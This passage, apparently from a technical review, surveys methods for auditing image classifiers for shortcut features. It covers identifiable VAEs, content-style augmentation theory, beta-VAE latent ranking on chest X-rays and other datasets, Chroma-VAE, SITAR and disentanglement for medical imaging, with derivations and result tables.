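The main drawback is having to assume linear mixing, though this may be more plausible for a network's activations than for the pixels of an X-ray. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a shortcut normally correlates with the core feature, but the auditor can often detect when it fails. A linear map usually can't make dependent non-Gaussian factors independent, so the recovered components will still show some dependence, for example between their squares. This check doesn't work when the mixing can be any nonlinear function, because the Darmois construction then always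 produces independent components, even if the true factors are dependent.

### Restricting the mixing function

An auditor could allow only certain kinds of nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, found very few results of this type, most under very restrictive conditions. One example is linear mixing followed by a separate distortion of each observed variable. That would cover a detector that responds nonlinearly to brightness, but not a patient who moves in the frame.

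Gresele and colleagues' restriction, independent mechanism analysis, rules out some of the standard counterexamples. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) call it a first step but not yet a full identifiability result. If the true mixing lies outside the permitted class, the model may fit badly, but it may also fit well with the wrong factors, which makes the failure hard to detect.

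### Why independent support is not enough

One could also weaken the independence assumption to allow for a shortcut. Two factors have independent support if every combination of their possible values can occur, however rarely. The Waterbirds dataset satisfies this, since a few waterbirds appear on land. In 2021, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan stated a theorem that independent support and bounded factors together determine a representation up to reordering its coordinates and transforming each one separately.

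Ghosh and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the true factors are uniform on the square $[-1, 1]^2$. Their map fixes every point outside a circle of radius $r < 1$ centered at the origin, and rotates every point $z$ inside it by the angle $a(\|z\| - r)$, for some nonzero constant $a$. The map is continuous and invertible, and the new factors are still uniformly distributed over the whole square.

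With $a = 3.6$ and $r = 0.9$, a point with $c = 0.4$ and $s = 0$ turns by −1.8 radians, about 103 degrees clockwise, and lands at (−0.09, −0.39). A difference in the core feature alone now appears almost entirely in the other coordinate. Wang and Jordan have since added an assumption about how two alternative representations relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues find it unclear what this assumption means for the process that generated the data, or whether the assumption can be tested.

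### An auxiliary variable that changes the factors

Many datasets come with a further variable $u$, such as the time of the scan, the hospital or the class label. Suppose that the factors are independent for each value of $u$, but that their distributions change with it:

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u)$$

Suppose data from two hospitals share two independent Gaussian factors, $c$ and $s$, where $s$ is the patient's position. In hospital A both factors have variance one, so every rotation of them fits the data equally well. In hospital B $c$ still has variance one, but $s$ has variance four. The 45-degree mixtures $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c-s)/\sqrt{2}$ then have a covariance of $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are not independent and the auditor can reject them.

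That example excludes rotations. Excluding nonlinear mixtures takes more values of $u$, and the argument in Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's paper shows how many. In slightly simplified form, suppose that the true factors $z$ and the learned coordinates $\hat{z}$ are both independent given $u$, with $z_i = v_i(\hat{z})$. The change-of-variables formula then gives, for every $u$,

$$\sum_j \hat{q}_j(\hat{z}_j, u) = \sum_i q_i\big(v_i(\hat{z}), u\big) + \log|\det J_v(\hat{z})|$$

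where $J_v$ is the matrix of derivatives of $v$. Now differentiate with respect to two different coordinates, $\hat{z}_j$ and $\hat{z}_k$. The left side vanishes. The determinant does not depend on $u$, so subtracting the same equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes it. What remains is

$$\sum_i \Big[\Delta q_i''\;\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i \;+\; \Delta q_i'\;\partial_j\partial_k v_i\Big] = 0$$

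where $\Delta$ marks the difference between $u$ and $u_0$, and the primes are derivatives with respect to the factor. For $n$ factors there are $2n$ unknowns, namely the products $\partial_j v_i\,\partial_k v_i$ and the second derivatives $\partial_j\partial_k v_i$. Every value of $u$ beyond the reference adds one equation. With $2n+1$ values, and provided that the equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. Each true factor then depends on only one learned coordinate.

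A factor that $u$ does not affect has a $\Delta q$ of zero, so it drops out of the equations. If only $m$ factors vary with $u$, then $2m+1$ values of $u$ are enough to give each of those factors its own coordinate, but the others may stay mixed.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this idea into a VAE, the identifiable VAE or iVAE. It replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on $u$:

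$$p(z_i \mid u) \propto Q_i(z_i)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is a fixed function, the $T_{ij}$ are $k$ fixed statistics of each factor, and the $\lambda_{ij}$ measure how $u$ changes them. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, the statistics are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$, so $k = 2$. The theorem requires $nk+1$ distinct values of $u$ for which the differences $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$ form an invertible matrix. Ten such Gaussian factors require 21 hospitals, and the 32 coordinates of Müller and colleagues' beta-VAE would require 65. If only the variances change, $k = 1$ and the required numbers of hospitals fall to 11 and 33.

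These assumptions recover the statistics $T$ up to an unknown linear map. When $k$ is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions leave only the order of the factors and a separate transformation of each one undetermined. When $k = 1$, the same result also requires a non-monotonic statistic, such as $z_i^2$. This excludes Gaussian factors when $u$ shifts only their means, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the linear ambiguity cannot be removed in that case. An auditor could easily meet it, for example if hospitals differ in how high patients sit on average but not in how much their positions vary.

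The main advantage for detecting shortcuts is that the factors may be correlated in the data as a whole. In Waterbirds, the background depends on the class, but within each class it is independent of which bird is in the picture. A prior that depends on the class can therefore represent the correlation without entangling the factors. But two classes provide only two values of $u$, which is enough to recover one factor if $k = 1$ and none if $k = 2$.

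The assumption of independence given $u$ can fail in several ways:

- The auditor computes $u$ from the image. If $u$ were $c + s$, then for any fixed $u$ each factor would determine the other. A hospital code guessed from the X-ray is suspect for the same reason.
- The factors depend on each other within each hospital. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients lying down, position and cloudiness remain correlated. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, the iVAE's prior cannot capture such dependence.

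Correlated coordinates within a hospital are a warning sign, but their absence is only weak evidence that the model has separated the factors, because it may have removed the correlation by entangling them.

Even a valid assumption guarantees recovery of the factors only under ideal training. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the conditions: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder whose family of distributions contains the true posterior, infinite data and a global optimum. In Khemakhem and colleagues' simulations, with up to five factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each, the iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE and two variants failed. The theorem requires only 11 segments for five factors with $k = 2$.

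The training method also matters. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner train a classifier to tell real pairs of $x$ and $u$ from pairs with shuffled $u$. A related older method trains a network to predict $u$ from $x$. In an experiment where $u$ was the segment label, Khemakhem and colleagues made one observed variable almost enough to predict it. The older method then classified well without separating the factors. A hospital's text marker in the corner of an X-ray could have the same effect. The iVAE, which has to model all of $x$, did not fail this way in the experiment.

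### Pairs of images that share most factors

An auditor may have pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, such as neighbouring frames of a video, instead of a variable for each image. The auditor doesn't need to know which factors changed. In 2020, Locatello and other researchers proposed the Ada-GVAE, a VAE for such pairs. Träuble and colleagues describe it and test it on correlated data.

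For each pair, the method measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's two distributions in each coordinate. It treats the coordinates with the largest divergences as changed and replaces the two distributions in every other coordinate with their average. It then decodes both images and applies the beta-VAE loss. Suppose the learned axes are the sum and difference of position and cloudiness, and only the position changes. Then both coordinates change, and averaging either one makes the reconstruction worse. If each axis matches one factor, only one coordinate changes and the other can safely be averaged, so training on such pairs favours the true axes.

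Träuble and colleagues trained 360 such models on Shapes3D images in which two factors were correlated. The images came in pairs that differed in one random factor, and the new value followed the correlation, so the pairs never showed an unusual combination. Even at the strongest correlation, the models still separated the factors much better than the unsupervised ones had, often with a perfect disentanglement score. Another 1,020 models, most of them trained on pairs sampled in other ways, showed the same trend.

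Two X-rays of one patient taken minutes apart would be a natural pair, because the lungs have hardly changed. But if position and exposure always change together, the pairs cannot be used to tell them apart. If everything changes between the two images, the divergences will show no clear gap between changed and shared coordinates.

### A few labels applied afterwards

An auditor who has already trained a VAE can try to repair it using a small number of images whose factor values are known. Träuble and colleagues first trained decision trees on these labels to find the two latents that mattered most for the two correlated factors. They then used the labels to fit a linear regression from those latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions.

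In the worked example with correlation 0.8, a regression of the known positions on the two latents would recover the shortcut exactly. Recovery is less exact with real latents. The table shows the average entanglement score for object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D. This score was 0.08 when the training data had no correlation.

| Labelled images | Strong correlation (σ = 0.2) | Medium correlation (σ = 0.4) |
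|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The score barely improves after the first 100 labels. It stays well above 0.08 at the strong correlation, so the remaining error probably comes from the linear correction. The method sometimes fails when more than two latents carry the correlated factors, or when a factor has no natural order, such as colour. A nonlinear correction can help in these cases.

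Labelled images in which the factors disagree, such as healthy patients in the position typical of sick ones, are especially valuable because they weaken the correlation between the factors. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.8 between two predictors multiplies the variance of their estimated coefficients by $1/(1-0.8^2)$, or about 2.8. The main drawback of this option is that someone must name a factor before labelling it, so it can help only with shortcuts that are already suspected.

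### Data augmentation and the recovery of a block

When real pairs are missing, an auditor can make artificial ones through data augmentation, which alters an image in ways that should not matter, such as cropping it or shifting its colours. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved what such pairs can recover.

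Their model divides the factors into two blocks, $z = (z_C, z_S)$. The content $z_C$ is whatever the augmentation never changes, and the style $z_S$ is whatever it may change. One smooth, invertible function $f$ produces both images:

$$x = f(z_C, z_S), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(z_C, \tilde{z}_S)$$

For each image, chance selects which of the style factors change. The factors may depend on each other within and between blocks, and content may even cause style. The theorem does require that

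- every combination of factor values has a positive probability density;
- every style factor has some chance of changing;
- the changes can reach all values in some small neighbourhood of the old one.

An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if $g(x) = h(z_C)$ for some invertible function $h$.

In the version closest to practice, the encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

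$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term makes the encoder give the two images of a pair similar codes. The entropy $H$ favors codes that are spread out evenly, which keeps the encoder from giving every image the same code. Contrastive learning, which pulls two versions of an image together and pushes different images apart, approximates this loss when it compares each image with many others.

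The proof has three steps:

1. A perfect solution exists. Take the true content and apply the Darmois construction to make it uniform. The result is the same for both images of a pair and has the greatest possible entropy. Every other minimiser must therefore also give identical outputs for each pair and a uniform distribution overall.
2. Suppose that a minimiser depended on some style factor. Because the encoder is smooth, its output would then rise or fall steadily with that factor over some small interval. The augmentation has a positive chance of moving the factor within that interval, which would give a pair with different outputs. That contradicts the first step, so the output depends on content alone.
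3. A smooth function that turns the content into a uniform distribution of the same dimension must be invertible, so no content is lost.

The Darmois construction prevents the recovery of single factors, but here it does no harm, because it scrambles only the inside of the block.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted content from the encoder's output with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. For style, $R^2$ was 0.07 when all the factors were independent, but 0.80 when style depended on content. So if an auditor finds that a learned content block predicts patient position, this does not show that the block contains position, because the prediction may come entirely from position's correlation with the lungs. The encoder also loses content if it has too few outputs, and starts to encode style if it has too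 many.

### Why a block is often enough

Suppose that the augmentation changes the nuisance factors and leaves the core features alone. To find out whether a model relies on any nuisance factor, the auditor can ask how much its output $F(x)$ still varies when the content is fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(F(x) \mid z_C)\big]$$

Since $h$ is invertible, fixing $h(z_C)$ is the same as fixing $z_C$. The scrambling inside the block therefore has no effect on the answer.

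In the worked example with correlation 0.8, the sum and difference latents barely distinguished the good model from the bad one. With $c$ as the content and $s$ as the style, fixing the content leaves no variance in the output of a model that uses only the core feature, but leaves $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, for a model that uses only the shortcut. The content block therefore separates the two models, although 36% understates the bad model's reliance on the shortcut because the calculation attributes the correlated part of the shortcut to the content. The auditor also has to estimate the remaining variance by predicting the output from the learned content block, and a poor prediction would make a good model appear to rely on the shortcut.

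When the augmentation can imitate a nuisance factor, an even simpler test is to give the model both images of a pair and compare the outputs. The learned block is useful when the auditor wants to compare real images of different patients with similar content.

### When the augmentation never changes the shortcut

The audit's result depends on which factors the augmentation changes. Cropping, flipping and recolouring a chest X-ray do not remove a chest drain, so the drain is content by definition. If a model relied entirely on the drain, its output would not vary at fixed content, and the auditor would wrongly clear it. Conversely, if changes in contrast hide faint cloudiness in the lungs, that core feature counts as style, and a sound model appears to rely on a nuisance.

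Von Kügelgen and colleagues observed something similar in rendered images of seven kinds of object whose colours, positions and lighting were known. They trained encoders with different augmentations and measured how well each encoder's output predicted each factor.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
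| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder retained the background colour perfectly but almost nothing about the object. Its class score was 0.14, about what guessing among seven classes would give. In theory it should have retained the class as content, since a crop does not change what the object is. When the researchers changed the true position factors and rendered the scene again, the encoder did retain the class, with a score of 1.00. Pixel augmentations can therefore do more, or less, than the auditor intends, and the researchers advise particular care in medical imaging.

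A text description can also separate core features from the rest. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the latents of a beta-VAE into a relevant and an irrelevant block. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the regions of a picture that fit a prompt such as "a bird". Training then ties the relevant block to those regions and the irrelevant block to the rest of the picture. The method needs no background labels, but no theorem guarantees the split. It also seems ill-suited to shortcuts that lie within the object, such as a drain inside the chest.

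### Unaligned domains

Auditors often have images from several sources, or domains, but no pairs that link images across them. For this case, *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) presents an identifiability theorem that needs only two domains. The theorem assumes that content has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of style, whose distribution differs between domains. The method looks for an invertible encoder whose content part has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of its style part. According to the paper, earlier results for nonlinear mixing also required all the individual factors to be independent of one another given the domain, and at least $2d_S+1$ domains for $d_S$ style factors.

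The two-domain result assumes that any set of content and style values, unless content alone defines it, has different probabilities in at least two domains. Continuous content can never satisfy this condition as stated. For example, one group combines patients who sit low and have above-median cloudiness with patients who sit high and have below-median cloudiness. If cloudiness is independent of position and has the same distribution in every hospital, this group makes up exactly half of each hospital's patients.

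The gap is serious enough that an auditor should not treat the two-domain theorem as a guarantee. If the content consists of two independent standard Gaussian factors, we can rotate them by an angle that depends on the style. The rotated pair has the same distribution in every domain and is statistically independent of the style, so it meets all of the method's requirements. Yet it changes whenever the style does, even if the content stays fixed.

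Shrestha and Fu's experiments show practical progress. On animal faces, their images varied about three times as much in style as those of the closest earlier method, at similar quality. But these scores measure the generated images, not whether the method recovered the true factors. They handle an unknown number of factors with a penalty that keeps the style code sparse, which may be useful even without the theorem.

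### From available information to recoverable factors

| Available information | Main assumption | What the auditor can recover | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only, linear mixing | independent factors, at most one Gaussian | each factor, up to order, sign and scale | components stay dependent, or axes shift between samples |
| Images only, general mixing | independent factors or independent support | nothing guaranteed | often not at all |
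| Auxiliary variable with $2m+1$ suitable values | factors independent given the variable | the $m$ factors that vary with it, up to order and rescaling | coordinates correlated within one value |
| Pairs that differ in a few factors | the other factors stay exactly the same | each factor that changes separately from the rest | no gap between changed and shared coordinates |
| About 100 images with known factor values | a few latents contain the factor | the labelled factors, approximately | poor predictions on further labelled images |
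| Augmentations | they change every nuisance factor and no core feature | the unchanged factors, as a block | known core features missing from the block |
| Two unpaired domains | content independent of style | nothing guaranteed | often not at all |

An auditor might have an archive of chest X-rays with diagnoses and hospital codes, but no record of artefacts such as drains or markers. Position affects the image nonlinearly, so linear ICA does not apply. The hospital code can serve as the auxiliary variable, but the number of hospitals limits how many factors the auditor can recover. For factors that vary in both mean and spread, two hospitals are too few to recover even one factor, three are enough for one, and eleven are enough for five.

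These will be the factors that differ between hospitals, perhaps position, exposure and contrast. The auditor can recognise their coordinates because only their fitted priors change from one hospital to the next. If some hospitals treat sicker patients, disease severity will also be one of these factors and will use up two of the available equations. A coordinate that varies by hospital may therefore not be a shortcut.

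Adding the diagnosis to the hospital code may help less than the apparent doubling of its values suggests. If patients' positions at a given hospital don't depend on their diagnosis, the extra values produce no new equations for position. The combined code is still worth using, because position and cloudiness are more likely to be independent among patients with the same diagnosis at the same hospital. It doesn't help when every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from another, as in the COVID-19 data, because the combined code then takes only two values.

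The guarantee does not extend to the chest drain. The theorem assumes continuous factors, but a drain is either present or absent. Doctors also insert drains because of the disease, so the two are dependent within every hospital, and probably also among patients with the same diagnosis, since severe cases are more likely to get a drain. Ordinary augmentations leave the drain in place. If the archive identifies patients, two X-rays of the same patient, taken just before and just after insertion, might isolate the drain. Otherwise somebody will have to label a hundred or so images for the presence of a drain.

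## Fitting a latent-variable model to the training data

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to fit a latent factor model to the training data, without using the classifier, and check which factors correlate with the label. Müller and colleagues did this with a beta-VAE on COVID-19 X-rays and found that patient position was one such factor. No theorem guarantees that a beta-VAE's latents are the true factors, so the method has to be judged by its results.

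### Ranking the latents and showing them to a person

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a beta-VAE on the images, without the labels and without data augmentation, which could hide a shortcut. Müller and colleagues start with 32 latents and $\beta = 1$, and cut the number of latents if some of them vary much less than the prior does. They then raise $\beta$ as far as they can while every latent still varies about as much as the prior. The final values ranged from 1.25 to 10.
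2. Encode every image and keep the mean of each latent.
3. Score each latent by how well it separates the classes.
4. For the latents with the highest scores, make traversals over the full range of values in the dataset. Also pull out the real images with the lowest and highest values, as a check on what the traversal seems to show.
5. Let a person name what each latent encodes and decide whether it is a shortcut, which takes knowledge of the task that the data do not contain.

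There are two scores. One is the maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance between classes:

$$\text{MPWD}_j = \max_{c,\,c'} \; W\big(p(z_j \mid y=c),\; p(z_j \mid y=c')\big), \qquad W(p,q) = \int |F_p(t) - F_q(t)|\,dt$$

Here $F_p$ and $F_q$ are the cumulative distribution functions. $W$ is the average distance the values of one class must move to turn its distribution into that of the other. If the two distributions have the same shape, $W$ is the difference between their means.

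For the other score, one freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on the latents, and adds up the sizes of its weights:

$$\text{pred}(z_j) = \sum_c |\theta_{jc}|$$

where $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight that connects latent $j$ to class $c$.

The two scores can disagree. If position varies more among sick patients but has the same average in both groups, the Wasserstein distance detects the difference and a linear classifier does not. If two latents carry the same information about the label, the classifier can split the weight between them, which lowers both in its ranking. The scores also depend on units, since doubling the scale of a latent doubles its Wasserstein distance and halves the weight the classifier needs. The tuning in step 1 helps with this by keeping the variances close to one.

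### Results on six datasets

Besides the three familiar benchmarks and the COVID-19 X-rays, Müller and colleagues used two less common datasets. Lemon Quality has 2,533 photographs in three classes: good lemons, bad lemons and empty background. The other dataset has 6,380 recordings of real and faked speech from the ASVspoof challenge, which they converted into spectrograms, images that show the strength of each frequency over time.

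| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by Wasserstein distance | Rank by classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| ASVspoof | silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

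The shortcut never ranked below third, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to review only the top three latents. A latent picked at random would land in the top three of 32 about 9% of the time, so the rankings are clearly informative. But the researchers chose three after seeing where the shortcuts ranked, and they already knew the shortcut in five of the six datasets. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has less reason to stop at three, particularly because a dataset can contain several shortcuts. The COVID-19 data, for example, also had the "left" and "right" markers.

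All six datasets contained a shortcut, so the results don't show how often a judge would raise a false alarm on clean data. The researchers also did not report a blind test, in which people interpret the traversals without knowing the answer. They expect any well-tuned VAE to capture the shortcut in one of its latents, but they give no figures for repeated runs. The random seed mattered a lot in Locatello and colleagues' experiments, so an auditor should fit the model several times with different seeds.

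The Lemon Quality dataset provides the best evidence for the method because, as far as the researchers know, nobody had noticed its shortcut before. Traversing the top latent changed the size of the lemon in the frame. Most photographs of bad lemons were close-ups, while the good lemons were further away, so a quality-control system could score well by judging the distance to the camera. Heatmaps of an ordinary classifier also hinted at this, since they highlighted the background for good lemons. The method's advantage over heatmaps is clearer on CelebA, because gender has no single location in the picture for a heatmap to highlight.

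Müller and colleagues' COVID-19 latent variable mixed the patient's position with lung appearance, but they see this as a sign that the method works even when factors are entangled. That seems fair for discovering shortcuts, because a person who sees the patient move in the frame will think of position.

Because the procedure never involves the classifier, it may find a shortcut that the classifier ignores. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from synthetic data for training language models by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. A classifier found a real statistical signal of authenticity in the data, but this signal made no measurable difference to how much the trained model relied on shortcuts. The paper recommends first checking the data, which takes little compute, and then running a causal test on the model if enough compute is available.

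### Isolating the shortcut in part of the latent space

Other methods bring a classifier into the fitting, though not the one under audit. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, divide the latents of a VAE into two blocks, $z = (z_1, z_2)$. The decoder receives both blocks, but a classifier trained at the same time receives only $z_1$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}(x) - \lambda \log p\big(y \mid \mu_1(x)\big)$$

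where $\mu_1(x)$ is the encoder's mean for $z_1$. If $z_1$ is small, it has room only for the cheapest information that predicts the label, and this is often the shortcut. The block $z_2$ takes up most of what the decoder still needs to rebuild the image. The researchers then freeze the encoder, discard the classifier and train a new one on $z_2$ alone.

An auditor can see what $z_1$ contains by keeping it fixed, drawing several random values for $z_2$, and decoding each one together with $z_1$. Whatever stays the same across the resulting pictures comes from $z_1$. Yang and colleagues tried this on CelebA after adding a small blue square to 90% of the portraits of blond people. When they fixed $z_1$, the faces and hair colours varied, but the square was always there. When they fixed $z_2$ instead, the pictures closely resembled the original person, with or without the square. This method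 quickly shows what a low-capacity classifier would pick up first, and it doesn't require separating the individual factors within a block.

On Coloured MNIST with the colours reversed at test time, the classifier on $z_1$ scored 14.5% and the one on $z_2$ scored 72.4%, close to the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would get. Raising $\beta$ lowered accuracy to 62.8% at $\beta = 10$ and 49.4% at $\beta = 100$. Yang and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and digit is the cause.

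The results on real X-rays are much weaker. The researchers combined 20,000 images from two sources, one with 90% negative cases and the other with 90% positive. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, which is not much better than guessing between two classes. They think the VAE does not model X-rays well enough to preserve all the signs of pneumonia. They also warn that the method may fail when the shortcut contains a lot of information, such as an entire background.

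Yang and colleagues got their best Coloured MNIST result with a classifier that takes a vote among the most similar training examples. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) replaced this kind of classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network, and most of the robustness disappeared. The block $z_2$ still contained the shortcut, only on a smaller scale. A small-scale feature has little effect on the distances between examples, but a regression can make up for the scale with a larger weight. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat $z_2$ as free of the shortcut.

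### Penalising sensitivity to the most correlated latents

Pal and colleagues' own method, SITAR, keeps all the latents and trains the classifier to depend less on some of them. It measures the correlation of each latent's mean with the label, and adds noise in proportion:

$$v_j = |\text{Corr}(\mu_j, y)|, \qquad \bar{z}_j = z_j + \alpha\, v_j\, e_j, \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The classifier $f$ has to predict the label from the noisy latents $\bar{z}$, and it pays a penalty if its output differs from its output on the clean ones. For small noise, $f(\bar{z}) - f(z)$ is approximately the sum of each latent's noise times the derivative of $f$ with respect to that latent. The noise terms are independent, so the expected penalty is

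$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\bar{z}) - f(z)\|^2 \;\approx\; \alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\|^2$$

This is known as Jacobian regularization, after the matrix of derivatives. Its strength here depends on each latent's correlation. A latent with a correlation of 0.8 gets 16 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.2.

On Coloured MNIST, when colour matched the label in every training image, standard training scored 0% on data with reversed colours and SITAR scored 70.3%. Adding equal noise to all latents gave no improvement. SITAR's accuracy fell to about 10% with a small $\beta$, which left the latents entangled.

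The table gives results for photographs. Pal and colleagues removed every image from the CelebA and Waterbirds training sets in which the shortcut didn't match the label, so the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue slides in which the model has to find tumours, with training data from three hospitals and test data from two others.

| Test | Standard training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
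|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair (shortcut: gender), worst group | 27.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, attractive (shortcut: smiling), worst group | 15.3% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 23.9% | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy at new hospitals | 81.6% | 74.5% | 83.3% |

The gains on CelebA are large, but SITAR's accuracy on Waterbirds is still well below chance, and the gain on Camelyon17 is smaller than the spread between runs. Pal and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to how hard it is to disentangle a background in pixel space. When they applied SITAR to the features of a pretrained network, its worst-group accuracy was 87.3%, against 72.6% for standard training. But that training set included the usual minority of birds on mismatched backgrounds, and the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

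### When the core feature is the better predictor

SITAR needs no human judge because it assumes that the latents most correlated with the label encode shortcuts. Pal and colleagues hypothesize that, in a disentangled representation, shortcut latents correlate more strongly with the label than core latents do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that methods that detect shortcuts automatically need more specific assumptions than those that leave the decision to an expert.

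This is false of the true features in two standard benchmarks. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. The core feature therefore has a correlation of 1 with the label. The shortcut's correlation with the label, calculated from the group sizes in the usual training sets, is about 0.87 for the background in Waterbirds and 0.31 for gender in CelebA. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a perfectly informative core feature with an imperfect shortcut one of the most canonical cases. Gender also came third on both scores in Müller and colleagues' rankings, behind latents that encoded something else.

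The hypothesis can still hold for the latents that a VAE actually learns. If a latent follows a feature imperfectly, and its errors are unrelated to the label, then

$$\text{Corr}(\text{latent}, y) = \text{Corr}(\text{latent}, \text{feature}) \times \text{Corr}(\text{feature}, y)$$

Suppose that one latent has a correlation of 0.9 with the background in Waterbirds, and another has a correlation of 0.5 with the type of bird. Their correlations with the label are then 0.78 and 0.5, so the latent for the shortcut ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends as much on how easily a VAE encodes each feature as on how well the feature predicts the label.

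A core feature may also be spread over several latents, each only modestly correlated with the label. That probably explains why SITAR did well on a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour matched the label 70% of the time and the digit matched it 75% of the time. Although the digit was the better predictor, SITAR scored 70.2% on reversed colours, against 66.7% for standard training. The risk of penalising the core feature is greatest when that feature is easy to encode and the shortcut is not. For example, hair colour affects a large part of a portrait, so a single latent may well capture it, and SITAR would then penalise it even though the classifier ought to use it.

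Correlation with the label would be a poor guide to what a classifier relies on even if the latents were perfect. Puli and colleagues show this with a linear classifier that takes 300 inputs. One input is the core feature, which always equals the label $y = \pm 1$. Another is the shortcut, which agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The other 298 are pure noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. In the training data, the core feature has a correlation of 1 with the label and the shortcut has 0.8, so SITAR's rule would penalise the core feature more.

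This happens because, among classifiers that all fit the data, standard training tends towards the one that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights. The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The classifier then uses the noise to memorise the training examples in which the shortcut is wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core feature does if the shortcut is large enough, there are few enough of these examples, and there are enough noise inputs.

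In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would, and this reliance increased with network depth.

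They found a similar pattern in photographs from Waterbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

A VAE's ranking largely does not reflect this effect. The VAE's prior pushes every latent towards a variance of one, whether the feature fills the image or only a corner of it, and correlation does not depend on scale anyway. A classifier may therefore rely heavily on a latent that is not near the top of the ranking. An auditor can reasonably use the ranking to decide which latents to examine first, but not to decide which are shortcuts or which the classifier uses.

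### Removing a known shortcut from medical images

Once an auditor has identified a shortcut and can label it, the latent space can be trained to separate it from the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of doing so. Their networks have no decoder. An encoder turns the image into four latents, two for the diagnosis ($z_1$) and two for the shortcut ($z_2$), and a linear classifier predicts each label from its own pair. Training minimises

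$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ is meant to measure the dependence between the two blocks. The benchmark includes three choices of $D$:

- distance correlation (dCor), which compares the distances between images in one block with those in the other, and detects nonlinear dependence as well as linear;
- mutual information, which a second neural network estimates during training (MINE);
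- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the two blocks.

The researchers also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to predict the shortcut from a single shared block while the encoder learns to prevent this. The simplest alternative was rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations of diagnosis and shortcut until the two labels are roughly independent.

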